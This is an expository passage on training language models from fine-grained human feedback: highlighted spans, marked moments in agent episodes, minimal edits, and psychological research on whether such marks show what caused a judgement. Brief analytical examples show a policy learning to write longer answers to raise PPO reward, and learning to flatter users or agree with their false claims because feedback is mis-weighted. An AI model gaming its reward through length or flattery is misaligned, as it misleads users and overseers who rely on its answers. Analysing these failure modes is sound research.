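A judge who looks for errors applies a standard, but people also react to things no standard covers, such as a dull opening or a helpful example. Researchers have therefore asked readers which spans they liked or disliked, and viewers of a recorded task when it went well or badly. They have also asked people for the smallest change that would improve an answer, which shows both where the problem was and what should replace it.

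### Liked and disliked spans

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, collected marks on long answers to demanding questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote questions that required deep use of restaurant and shop reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and papers on artificial intelligence. One task was to design a staff training programme based on a review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, then wrote two answers to each question.

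In a pilot study, three annotators explained each mark in their own words. The researchers turned these explanations into a list of 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one, including factual errors, wordiness and disagreement. Four new annotators then highlighted spans in both answers, ticked the listed reasons that applied to each span, and finally chose the better answer. Anyone who liked what a passage said but disliked its style could highlight it twice.

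In the dataset's 277 answers, annotators marked 1,303 spans they disliked but only 145 they liked. They highlighted about 115,000 words in total, an average of 79 per span and more than 400 per answer. A typical mark therefore covers a paragraph or a long sentence, and readers need the annotator's reasons to tell what was wrong inside it.

### Rewriting one span at a time

CH-Wang and colleagues used the marks to make preference pairs rather than turning them into rewards. They gave Llama its own answer, the source document and one annotator's marks and reasons, and asked it to fix one disliked span at a time, from left to right. Llama could also change nearby words to keep the text coherent. This turned each answer into a chain of improved versions, $a^0, a^1, \dots, a^*$. A program compared successive versions and rejected chains that changed too much in one step. Each step in the remaining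 chains gave one preference pair, with the later version as the winner.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on such pairs without a reward model. For a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one.

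Pairs that differ in only one place make credit assignment much easier. The tokens before the edit are identical in both versions, so their log-probabilities cancel. The log-probabilities of the tokens after the edit cancel only approximately, because the same words follow different text.

Suppose a judge prefers the booking record with Lisbon, 3 May and "Thank you" to the one with Porto, 3 May and "Thank you". The untrained policy chooses each field independently, so only the city gets an update. If the rejected record had ended in "Many thanks", the comment would have been updated as strongly as the city. Two answers that a model writes separately differ almost everywhere, so nearly every token gets an update.

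DPO can also fail when the preferred and rejected texts differ only slightly, because its loss depends only on relative probabilities. Suppose Lisbon is preferred to Porto, and a policy writes each with probability 0.4 and Faro with probability 0.2. Training could lower Lisbon to 0.1 and Porto to 0.001. The loss would improve, but the policy would now write Faro about 90 percent of the time. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes this fall in the preferred text's probability as a particular risk when the two texts are nearly the same.

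CH-Wang and colleagues saw training break down completely in some runs that used DPO on stepwise edits. They therefore tried four loss functions, including one that penalises any fall in the preferred text's probability, and used separate validation prompts to choose the best one for each kind of data. DPO worked best for ordinary comparisons, and APO-down for all the rewrites.

### Ratings of the trained models

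The researchers compared seven models by Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess. The chance that people prefer model $i$ to model $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}},$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two scores. Four people judged answers to 40 new prompts, and an automatic judge based on GPT-4 compared answers to 138:

| Training data | Preference pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
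|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Full rewrites, imitation only | 0 | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edit in each chain | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The model trained on all the stepwise edits scored 169 points above the one trained on ordinary comparisons, which means people would prefer it about 73 percent of the time. It scored only 22 points above the model trained on full rewrites, so people would prefer it to that model 53 percent of the time.

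A lead of 22 points is too small to establish with this much data. People made 263 comparisons, about 12 or 13 for each pair of models. The 95 percent interval for the full-rewrite score minus the stepwise score runs from −155 to +52 points. It includes zero, so full rewrites could be just as good or better. The automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons, and its interval, from −57 to +31, also includes zero.

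With equal numbers of pairs, the stepwise edits scored 8 points higher than the full rewrites with human judges and 15 points lower with the automatic judge, so there is no good evidence that dividing the rewrite into steps helped. The advantage over ordinary comparisons is better supported. The interval for that difference only just excludes zero with human judges (−247 to −4), but is well below zero with the automatic judge (−291 to −207).

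Where the edits fall in the answer seems to matter. The first edits and the sample of stepwise edits each supplied 277 pairs, with one change per pair, yet the automatic judge scored them 167 points apart. A first edit always fixes the earliest disliked span, while the sample includes changes throughout the answer. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that marking one span per answer may be enough. But many of the sampled pairs come from the middle of a chain, where Llama had already fixed earlier spans that people had marked.

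### How much the human marks contributed

CH-Wang and colleagues did not train a model on rewrites that Llama made without human marks, and they acknowledge that they have not tried letting the model provide the feedback. Llama had the source document, so it might have found many of the faults itself. The 147-point gap between ordinary comparisons and full rewrites could therefore come largely from the rewriting and very little from the marks.

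Other evidence suggests this is a serious possibility. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) reports experiments with a similar Llama model and four comparable preference datasets. The largest improvement came from a dataset in which an AI model revised the answers without human marks.

A second control could keep the number and length of the marks but move them to random spans with random reasons. If rewrites based on those marks trained an equally good model, the locations and reasons people chose would have added little. The researchers also suggest leaving out the reasons, so the model has to guess what was wrong with each span.

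Annotating a pair of answers took 455 seconds, only 36 seconds longer than the 419 it took just to choose the better one. CH-Wang and colleagues explain that people already have to read both answers closely and think through their reasons to choose. But in those 36 seconds, annotators made about ten highlights and ticked about 40 reasons, which leaves less than four seconds per highlight. That is surprisingly fast, and a larger study might well find that annotating adds more time.

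The researchers also calculate that marking yields about ten preference pairs in the time a comparison yields one, though they warn against simply counting pairs. Their results support the warning, since a model trained on 1,303 stepwise pairs was not clearly better than one trained on 277.

### Whether differing marks are incomplete or contradictory

All four annotators worked on the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, which is on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. If each answer wins about half the time, a kappa of 0.47 means that two annotators choose the same winner about 74 percent of the time.

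People also change their minds about such choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use stored information about a person, ten participants repeated their judgements after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The 68 percent isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure, partly because these participants could also choose "about the same".

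Agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this does not mean the annotators disagreed, because they had not been asked to mark everything good or bad. Each could have left out spans that they would have accepted as reasonable if someone else had marked them. On this view, the marks are incomplete, and their differences show the range of preferences that a model should accommodate.

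This is plausible, since matching exact boundaries is a strict test. In the study of marks by error type, Wu, Hu and colleagues found that workers rarely chose the same span but usually agreed on whether a sentence contained an error. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), which studies raters who revise existing error marks on translations, also supports the reply. It reports that a main benefit of a second look is the chance to find missed errors.

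However, the same raters changed other people's marks more than their own, so some of the difference between people is probably real disagreement. Annotators also chose different winners about a quarter of the time, which suggests real disagreement because a choice between two answers can't be incomplete the way a set of marks can. A direct test would show annotators each other's marks and ask whether they agree, disagree or had not noticed the problem.

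If people mark only some of the faults, the absence of a mark is no evidence that the text is good. Giving every unmarked word a positive weight, as Kreutzer and colleagues did in translation, would then reward the faults people missed. Rewriting avoids most of this problem because unmarked text usually stays the same in both versions, so training neither rewards nor penalizes it much.

Rewriting does not resolve disagreements between readers. If one reader dislikes a joke and another enjoys it, a chain based on the first reader's marks trains the policy to leave the joke out for everyone. To learn to accommodate both, the policy would need some information about which reader it is writing for.

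### Good and bad moments

People can also mark moments instead of words. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that DeepMind trained to act in a simulated house. A person gives an instruction or asks a question in ordinary language, and the agent moves objects or replies. The agents had first learned by imitating human players.

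Recordings of such sessions are hard to compare because they may involve different rooms, conversations and tasks, so the team asked raters to judge moments within one recording. Raters could move back and forth through a five-minute video from the agent's viewpoint and click whenever something good or bad happened.

Raters gave a positive mark when the agent completed an instruction or came closer to completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf would each get a positive mark. Picking up another object or going into the wrong room would get a negative one. Raters also marked whether each of the agent's remarks was correct and relevant.

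The team collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one rater, so the team had little opportunity to measure reliability.

### From marked moments to a reward

The researchers trained a network to give a number $U(x_{\le t})$, the utility, to everything that has happened in an episode up to time $t$. They call their method the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model. Bradley–Terry is the formula that reward models use for comparisons between two texts, and here it compares two times, $t_1$ and a later $t_2$, in the same episode. With $\Delta = U(x_{\le t_2}) - U(x_{\le t_1})$, the loss is

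$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\Delta) & \text{if all marks between them are positive,} \\ -\log \sigma(-\Delta) & \text{if all are negative,} \\ C\,\Delta^2 & \text{if there are none,} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ sets how strongly utility should stay level when nobody marks anything. Training skips any pair of times with both kinds of mark between them.

Suppose a rater watches the record with Lisbon and 5 March appear field by field, and gives the city a positive mark and the date a negative one. The network learns that utility should rise at the city, fall at the date and stay level at the comment. It skips the comparison between the empty record and the finished one because there is both a positive and a negative mark between them, so this episode alone does not teach it which of the two is better.

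The reward for each step is the change in utility,

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t).$$

Utility is the only reward that defines the task here, unlike in potential-based shaping, so errors in it can change what the agent learns to do.

The marks determine the direction of each reward better than its size. Consider a kind of event that raters mark as good in a fraction $q$ of cases and as bad in the rest. Taken on its own, the loss is smallest when

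$$\Delta = \ln \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

An event that raters approve of 90 percent of the time would get a reward of 2.2, and one they approve of 75 percent of the time would get 1.1. The reward reflects how consistently people approve of an event, which may have little to do with how much the event helps finish the task. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every mark as equally important.

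They also warn that it could produce short-sighted agents. Raters may find it easier to judge immediate events than long-term consequences, and the agent may then avoid an action that looks like a step backwards even when the task requires it, such as taking a book off the shelf to make room for the duck. The team's discount factor of 0.96 makes this more likely, because a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 2 percent of its value.

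The researchers also tried a simpler model that predicted the marks themselves, and used its predictions as rewards. It improved on imitation but did significantly worse than the utility model. One possible reason is that raters clicked only about once every 21 seconds, so the simpler model had to learn exactly when they would click. The utility model only had to learn what changed between two times, and could use many pairs of times around the same click.

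### Results with marked moments

The team trained new agents by replaying recorded instructions in the same starting room and letting the agents act freely. Replayed instructions cannot teach real conversation, because the recorded person never reacts to what the agents do. Training combined the learned reward with continued imitation of human players.

People then gave the agents new instructions in live sessions and judged that the agent trained on both succeeded 89 percent of the time. That was 93 percent of the human success rate and significantly better than the agent trained only by imitation. On an automatic test of placing one object next to another, the success rate roughly doubled.

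The agent also outperformed an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters, so a larger network did not explain the gain. In a separate tower-building experiment, the researchers collected marks on the improved agent and trained again, and the resulting agent scored higher than human players.

The improvement was larger for moving and handling objects than for answering questions, so the method may help less with text. The experiments show that marked moments can supply a useful reward, but they did not include an agent trained on one overall rating per episode, so they don't show whether marking moments is a better use of raters' time than judging whole episodes.

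### The smallest repair

An editor who changes as little as possible also shows where the problem was. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such edits to give each token a reward. The abstract describes asking annotators to make the edits, but in the experiment Anthropic's language model Claude-2 made them all.

The researchers took the less preferred answer from each pair in AlpacaFarm, a collection of data and tools for studying human feedback. They asked Claude-2 to make the answer more helpful with minimal changes, then paired the edited version with the original. In one example, an answer lists oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The edit replaces iron with aluminium and rewrites a later sentence about its uses.

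The reward model gives each token a reward $r_t$, and the score of an answer is the average over its tokens. If both versions have $T$ tokens and the unchanged tokens keep the same rewards, the training loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in U} r_t^{\text{new}} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in U} r_t^{\text{old}}\right),$$

where $U$ is the set of changed positions. Training raises the rewards of all the new tokens equally and lowers those of the tokens they replaced.

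When an editor corrects the record with Porto and 5 March, both fields get credit. If the editor also changes the comment from "Thank you" to "Many thanks", the new comment gets as much credit as Lisbon, although it doesn't affect the booking.

The method thus assumes, as Xu and colleagues openly state, that edits improve the response and that the editor changes only what needs changing. Random rewording would average out over many examples, but an editor's habit of replacing one harmless phrase with another would not. The human translators in Kreutzer and colleagues' study also made unnecessary changes, so the problem isn't limited to language models.

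Additions cause another difficulty. Suppose an original answer has 100 tokens with an average reward of $\bar r$, and the editor adds 20 tokens with an average reward of $r_{\text{new}}$. If the rewards of the old tokens stay the same, the difference between the two scores is

$$\frac{100\,\bar r + 20\,r_{\text{new}}}{120} - \bar r = \frac{r_{\text{new}} - \bar r}{6}.$$

Training can increase this difference by raising the reward for the added text or by lowering the reward for all the existing text. Text the editor left alone may therefore get some of the blame for what was missing. This happens in practice, because some of Claude-2's supposedly minimal edits added whole sentences.

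The reward model scores an answer by averaging its token rewards, but PPO adds them up. A 100-token answer with an average reward of 0.6 gets a higher score than a 200-token answer with an average of 0.5, but a lower total reward (60 versus 100). Unless something else controls length, the policy can increase its total reward by writing longer answers, even if the reward model scores them lower.

### Results with minimal edits

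Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an early Llama model, and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences, one reward per answer | 46.5% ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs, one reward per answer | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs, one reward per token | 51.6% ± 1.8 |

The edited data improved performance by 4.7 points, and token rewards added only 0.4, well within the uncertainty. PPO reached its best performance in two hours with token rewards, versus four with ordinary training.

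Part of the 4.7 points may reflect Claude models' preferences, because Claude-2 made the edits and a Claude model judged the results. The baseline's win rate comes from the earlier AlpacaFarm study, so other differences between the experiments may also have affected the comparison. A reward model trained on the edited pairs identified the better answer 85.2 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for one trained on the original pairs. If the test pairs also contained edits, some of that difference could come from the first model recognising Claude-2's style.

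An edited pair already shows where the answer changed, and a reward model that gives one score per answer can learn from that contrast. The small gain from token rewards therefore doesn't show that location is unimportant. Measuring the value of location would require pairs whose answers differ in quality by the same amount but are worded differently throughout.

### Corrections made by people

People made the edits in *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a study of models that describe images. These models often hallucinate, meaning they describe things that are not in the picture. Annotators corrected about 1,400 responses, which averaged 64 words, and changed an average of 2.65 segments in each. The researchers then trained on the pairs of original and corrected responses, using a version of DPO that gives each corrected token five times the weight of an unchanged one.

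They tested the model on 146 examples, where people looked for hallucinations in each response:

| Model | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Original | 74.7% |
| Trained on ordinary questions about images | 65.1% |
| Also trained on corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5% |
| Also trained on corrections, extra weight on corrected tokens | 55.5% |

The corrections themselves clearly improved the results, but the extra weight changed the result for only about three of the 146 responses. Ordinary DPO did slightly better on errors about numbers. As with the edited pairs of Xu and colleagues, the training data already showed where the corrections were, so the extra weight added little.

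Yu and colleagues also found that 200 corrected responses reduced hallucinations about as much as a set of overall rankings ten times as large. But the rankings came from another project, so the datasets differed in more than the kind of feedback.

When someone corrects a text, nobody has to judge separately which version is better, because the editor intends the new one to be an improvement. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) uses translators' corrections as preference pairs for this reason. But the corrected version may still be far from good. For example, someone in a hurry might correct the city in a booking record and overlook the date.

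Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, studied such partial repairs. Training a policy to imitate the edited text teaches it the remaining faults too, while a preference pair only conveys that the edit was an improvement. The researchers used language models as simulated users, some of whom made every change they wanted and some only a few. They then measured how much a thorough user still had to edit new summaries, relative to the length of each summary:

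| Training | Thorough edits | Partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Preference pairs with DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation barely helped when the edits were partial. DPO did better in that case, but with thorough edits it made the summaries worse than no training. Combining the two losses worked best for summaries, but DPO alone was better for emails after training on partial edits. Real users may edit less consistently than language models with a fixed list of preferences.

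### What each question can express

The booking record shows how the questions differ. The table gives the natural response to each case, assuming that the customer wanted Lisbon on 3 May:

| Case | Liked or disliked spans | Good or bad moments | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, 5 March | Like the city, dislike the date | Positive at the city, negative at the date | Change the date |
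| Porto, 5 March | Dislike both | Negative at both | Change both |
| Ground-floor request missing | Mark nearby text as incomplete | No obvious moment | Add the request |
| Greeting and sign-off in different languages | Dislike either or both, with a reason | Negative at the sign-off | Change either one |
| A comment the customer enjoys | Like the comment | Nothing, since it doesn't advance the booking | Leave it alone |

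A repair is the clearest way to show an omission, because the editor supplies what was missing. A highlight can only mark existing text, but the annotator's reason for it can indicate that something is missing. CH-Wang and colleagues' list of reasons includes that a span feels incomplete, leaves out other perspectives or lacks useful detail, and annotators could also comment on the whole answer. A simpler method appears in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a study of how people evaluate translations, where the interface adds the word "[MISSING]" to the text and annotators highlight it when the translation leaves something out.

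Marking moments can help a policy correct an omission only if other attempts include what was left out. If raters give a positive mark whenever a record includes the ground-floor request, records without it don't get that increase in utility, and the policy can learn to include it. But if the policy never mentions the request, raters can't mark it, and the reward model never learns that it matters.

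Marking liked spans is the easiest way for annotators to express praise. Edits don't show which text was excellent, because an editor leaves both excellent and merely acceptable text unchanged. But the annotators in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues marked only about one liked span for every two answers, and the rewriting procedure made no preference pairs from those marks. A policy trained this way learns mostly what to avoid, even though the annotators could mark what it should keep.

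## Whether a mark shows what caused the rating

A highlight, a click or a correction shows which part of an output a judge singled out. To use it as credit, one has to assume that this part is why the output got its rating, and that the policy should therefore write such parts more or less often. That argument has five premises:

1. The judge noticed whatever moved the rating.
2. The judge can report it.
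3. The cause lies in a part of the output, not in an omission or a combination of parts.
4. The part's effect on this rating matches its effect on the policy's expected reward.
5. A model trained on the marks also marks new outputs correctly.

Even if each of the five premises held for 90 percent of marks, independently of the others, all of them would hold for only 59 percent. A mark can still be useful when a premise fails. If someone marks a wrong date, the date is worth correcting even if the judge gave a low rating because of the tone. In that case the mark is evidence of a fault but doesn't explain the rating.

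### Noticing a cause and reporting it

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot say what influenced their judgements. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) uses this work to question how developers collect human preferences for training language models.

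A similar bias could affect a judge who compares two answers side by side. If the judge prefers an answer partly because it is on the right of the screen, no span caused that part of the preference, but the judge will still find something to highlight.

People can also notice something without noticing its effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then asked them to name a detergent. Over eight such questions, memorising a related pair doubled the average share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

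In a third experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent. He was friendly in one version and cold in the other, with the same accent and appearance in both. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and believed it had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made the accent irritating. In the same way, a reader who dislikes an answer overall could mark sentences that would have seemed fine in a better one.

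Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain a judgement, they rely on a general theory of what usually influences such judgements, without remembering how they made it. Outsiders who only read a description of the experiments gave much the same mistaken reasons as the participants.

One could therefore check marks by showing other people an answer and its rating and asking them to guess what the judge had marked. If their guesses matched the judge's marks as closely as the judge's own marks from a second sitting did, the marks would contain little private information about that judge. The marks could still be right, because a general theory of what annoys readers is often correct.

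### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested people's explanations with a conjuring trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter secretly handed people the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

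People noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. The figure was at most 26 percent when it included everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike.

Raters who did not know which trials contained a swap rated the reasons for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real ones. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had. Others described the face they had actually chosen, so people sometimes still gave their original reasons. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

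Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of comparison that RLHF uses. Fifty online workers each read pairs of answers from an AI system and chose the better one. In a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the rejected answer, labeled as the worker's choice, and asked for a justification. The workers detected only 9 percent of the 200 swaps. One worker chose an answer about why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, as specific and accurate.

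The workers may not have had strong preferences. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, and the justification page did not show the two answers side by side. The swap also came after the worker had chosen, so it shows that the explanation can be wrong but not that the choice was. Wu concludes that preference labels themselves are unstable, which goes further than this experiment can support.

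The choice blindness experiments show that a false explanation can look just like a true one, so a developer can't use judges' confidence or the amount of detail they give to pick out the valid marks. The experiments don't prove that people's ordinary explanations are false. Someone might explain a real choice correctly but, when the experimenter swaps it for another option, look for merits in whatever is in front of them.

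### When self-reports deserve more trust

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies. A reanalysis of one of those studies found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations where people would be wrong. They also acknowledged that people may sometimes have been right to name another influence as more important, but this is a weak defence of the answers people gave about identical stockings, which had no real difference in quality to notice.

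Other psychologists defended reports people give during a task about what they are attending to at that moment, which depend less on memory and inference than explanations given afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from questions asked seconds or minutes later, and they left open whether interrupting people during the judgement, or coaching them, would produce accurate reports.

This is a reason to collect marks while people read. Annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study highlighted spans before choosing the better answer, so they could not have been highlighting to justify a choice they had already entered. Wu also recommends that judges state their criteria before committing to a preference.

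However, marking first can change the rating. A reader who has just highlighted five faults may give a lower score than one who only read the answer. The marks would then explain the rating well, but the rating would reflect ordinary users' reactions less accurately. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning judges to mark before rating, after rating or not at all, and comparing the average scores.

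### Causes that have no place in the text

As the booking record showed, a failure can come from a missing request, or from a greeting and sign-off that are each acceptable but don't match. Causes are even harder to locate in longer texts. An answer may be too long without having any clearly unnecessary sentence, or it may begin formally and become chatty halfway through. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of people and language models, recommends combining span marks with another method when judging omissions or overall style.

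Repairs are also hard to learn from when their changes help only in combination. CH-Wang and colleagues are unsure whether every step in their chains of rewrites improves the answer. A half-revised answer may be worse than the original because its style or aims are inconsistent, even though the original and final versions are both coherent. Training on the step from the original to the half-revised answer would teach the policy to prefer the worse text.

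An annotation tool could let judges link several spans in one mark, attach a comment to the whole answer, or say that no particular part decided the rating. Without the last option, a judge who disliked an answer for its length would have to mark a span anyway, and nobody could tell that span from one that affected the rating.

### Reliability and validity

Studies of marks usually measure whether people mark the same parts (reliability), but credit assignment needs the marked parts to be the ones that affected the rating (validity). Suppose a wrong date, a cold greeting and a confusing explanation all lower a reply's rating. If three judges each mark a different one, all their marks are valid even though no two judges agree. Judges can also agree perfectly on an invalid mark, for example if all three mark an obvious spelling mistake that did not affect their ratings.

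The low agreement on exact spans in long answers could therefore mean that the marks are wrong, or that each judge listed only some of the causes. The best way to combine marks from several people depends on which is true.

Suppose each of five judges marks any real cause with probability 0.4 and any harmless part with probability 0.1. One rule keeps every part that at least one judge marked, and the other keeps only the parts that a majority marked:

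| Rule | Real causes kept | Harmless parts kept |
|---|---|---|
| At least one judge | 92% | 41% |
| At least three of five judges | 32% | 1% |

A majority vote removes nearly all the random mistakes, but also two-thirds of the real causes. Neither rule removes a mistake that everyone makes, such as marking the spelling error. Adding judges would make that mistake look better supported, so testing validity requires a method that doesn't depend on agreement.

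### Changing the marked part and rating again

A direct test treats the mark as a prediction. If the marked part lowered the rating, then improving it should raise the ratings given by people who never saw the original, and by more than improving some other part would. The test has four steps:

1. A judge rates an answer and marks the part behind the rating.
2. An editor makes two new versions, one that rewrites the marked part and one that rewrites an unmarked part of the same length. The editor receives the same instruction for both and does not know which part the judge marked.
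3. Fresh judges rate the original and the two new versions, each judge seeing only one of the three.
4. The researchers compare the average ratings.

The measure of validity is

$$E = \bar R_{\text{marked part changed}} - \bar R_{\text{unmarked part changed}}.$$

The test also needs a rewrite of an unmarked part, because careful rewriting might improve any sentence. Comparing both versions with the original shows whether either change raised the rating. If $E$ is near zero, the mark located the cause no better than a random choice from the rest of the text.

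The test is small enough for a research group to run. Suppose ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 and the true difference between the versions is half a point. About 250 ratings of each version would detect that difference four times out of five, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The ratings could come from 250 different answers, with one new judge for each version of each answer. This would show whether marks are valid on average, but not which individual marks are valid.

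For the booking record with Lisbon and 5 March, correcting the date raises the reward from 0 to 1 and changing the comment has no effect, so $E = 1$. With Porto and 5 March, both fields are wrong, but the test would reject both marks, the same weakness as the flip test. The researchers would also need a version in which the editor changes all the marked parts together, and another in which the editor changes the same number of unmarked parts.

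Ratings from fresh judges also show what affects a typical rating, which may differ from what affected this one. If the original judge hates exclamation marks and nobody else minds them, the test would reject a truthful report. Testing the report itself would require the same judge to rate the new versions, preferably after forgetting the original.

No published study appears to have run this test on spans people marked in a model's output. The closest precedent is another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. In it, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the full scene, while others read a version that left out the description of the baby's messy crib, the description of the baby, or both. The students then rated the scene's emotional impact.

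Removing either passage changed the average rating by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86 percent of the students who had read about the crib said the passage had increased the scene's impact. If they had been marking the text, many might have highlighted it.

Marks might still be more accurate than the students' answers in this experiment. The researchers chose which passages to ask about, while a judge with a highlighter can choose the most important part of the whole text. A passage with no average effect could also have had opposite effects on different readers. But the students confidently agreed on a passage that made no measurable difference, and a reliability study would miss that kind of error.

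Researchers ran a similar comparison on algorithms in the TIDE experiments, where disturbing the highest-weighted tokens lowered a model's accuracy far more than disturbing random tokens. For human marks, the rewritten answers collected by CH-Wang and colleagues would be a good starting point, because they already contain changes to disliked spans. They lack matching changes to unmarked spans and new ratings of each version. CH-Wang and colleagues say they cannot estimate how much each rewrite improved an answer without asking judges.

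### From one rating to the expected reward

Even a mark that passes this test may be the wrong signal for training. Suppose a policy opens half its answers with a compliment to the user, before it has worked out the answer. Judges add one point for the compliment if the answer turns out to be right and take off two points if it turns out to be wrong, because flattery followed by a mistake is annoying. If 60 percent of the answers are right, the compliment's average effect on the rating is

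$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2,$$

so the policy should pay fewer compliments. Now suppose that every judge notices and reports this effect perfectly, marking the compliment as liked in the right answers and disliked in the wrong ones. If training counts each mark as +1 or −1, the average is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 1 = +0.2,$$

and the policy learns to pay more of them. Every mark is valid, yet the update goes in the wrong direction because the marks do not show how much each compliment mattered. Judges could instead say how many points a part gained or lost, but that would ask even more of their self-knowledge.

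The choice of answers can also cause this error. If the developers collect marks mainly on good answers, judges will mostly like the compliment, and even marks of the right size will give it too much credit. The credit should reflect the compliment's average effect over everything the policy might write next, weighted by how often the policy writes each continuation.

Changing one part of a finished answer doesn't measure that average either, because the rest of the text stays the same. An opening compliment, for example, might lead the policy to agree with a user's false claim three sentences later, and a judge would then mark the false claim. To include this effect, researchers would have to change the opening, let the policy write several new continuations and have people rate them all. VinePPO uses the same resampling, but with people as the raters it would require far too many ratings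 for routine training.

### Training a model on stated reasons

Stated reasons can help a model learn even without proof that they caused the judgement. In 2007, Omar Zaidan and colleagues asked people who were labelling film reviews as positive or negative to highlight the passages that supported the label, which they called "rationales". They made copies of each review with a rationale removed, and trained a classifier to be more certain of the label for the original than for the copies. This improved its accuracy. CH-Wang and colleagues cite the study for another finding, that making reasons explicit adds little to an annotator's work.

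The method assumes that a review supports its label less strongly without the rationale. This is weaker than assuming that the rationale caused the annotator's judgement. The annotator may have recognised a negative review from its first line and then marked a clear insult in the fourth paragraph. The classifier can still learn from that insult what negative reviews contain.

Deleting text can test whether a classifier relies on the passages a person highlighted. If it does, it should still give the right label when it reads only those passages, and become less certain when it reads only the rest. A human rationale can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, a person may highlight one sentence of praise and stop because that is enough, while the classifier finds five more in the remaining text. The classifier might also rely on something no person would cite, such as the name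 of a director whose films usually get good reviews. A failed test therefore does not show that the person's reason was wrong.

A language model has to learn from marks on a limited number of outputs and then judge millions of new ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, measured how well a model can do this. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a critique of each output and then quote the good and poor spans it referred to. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learned to produce both the critique and the spans. During PPO training, each token received +1 if it was in a good span, −1 if it was in a poor span, and 0 otherwise.

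The table compares the reward model's negative marks with GPT-4o's. The last column shows how often people accepted the reward model's spans, good or poor, in a separate check of 100 outputs per task:

| Task | Its negative tokens that GPT-4o also marked | GPT-4o's negative tokens that it found | Spans that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 58% | 43% | 86% |
| Open questions | 46% | 22% | 82% |
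| Program code | 84% | 71% | 94% |

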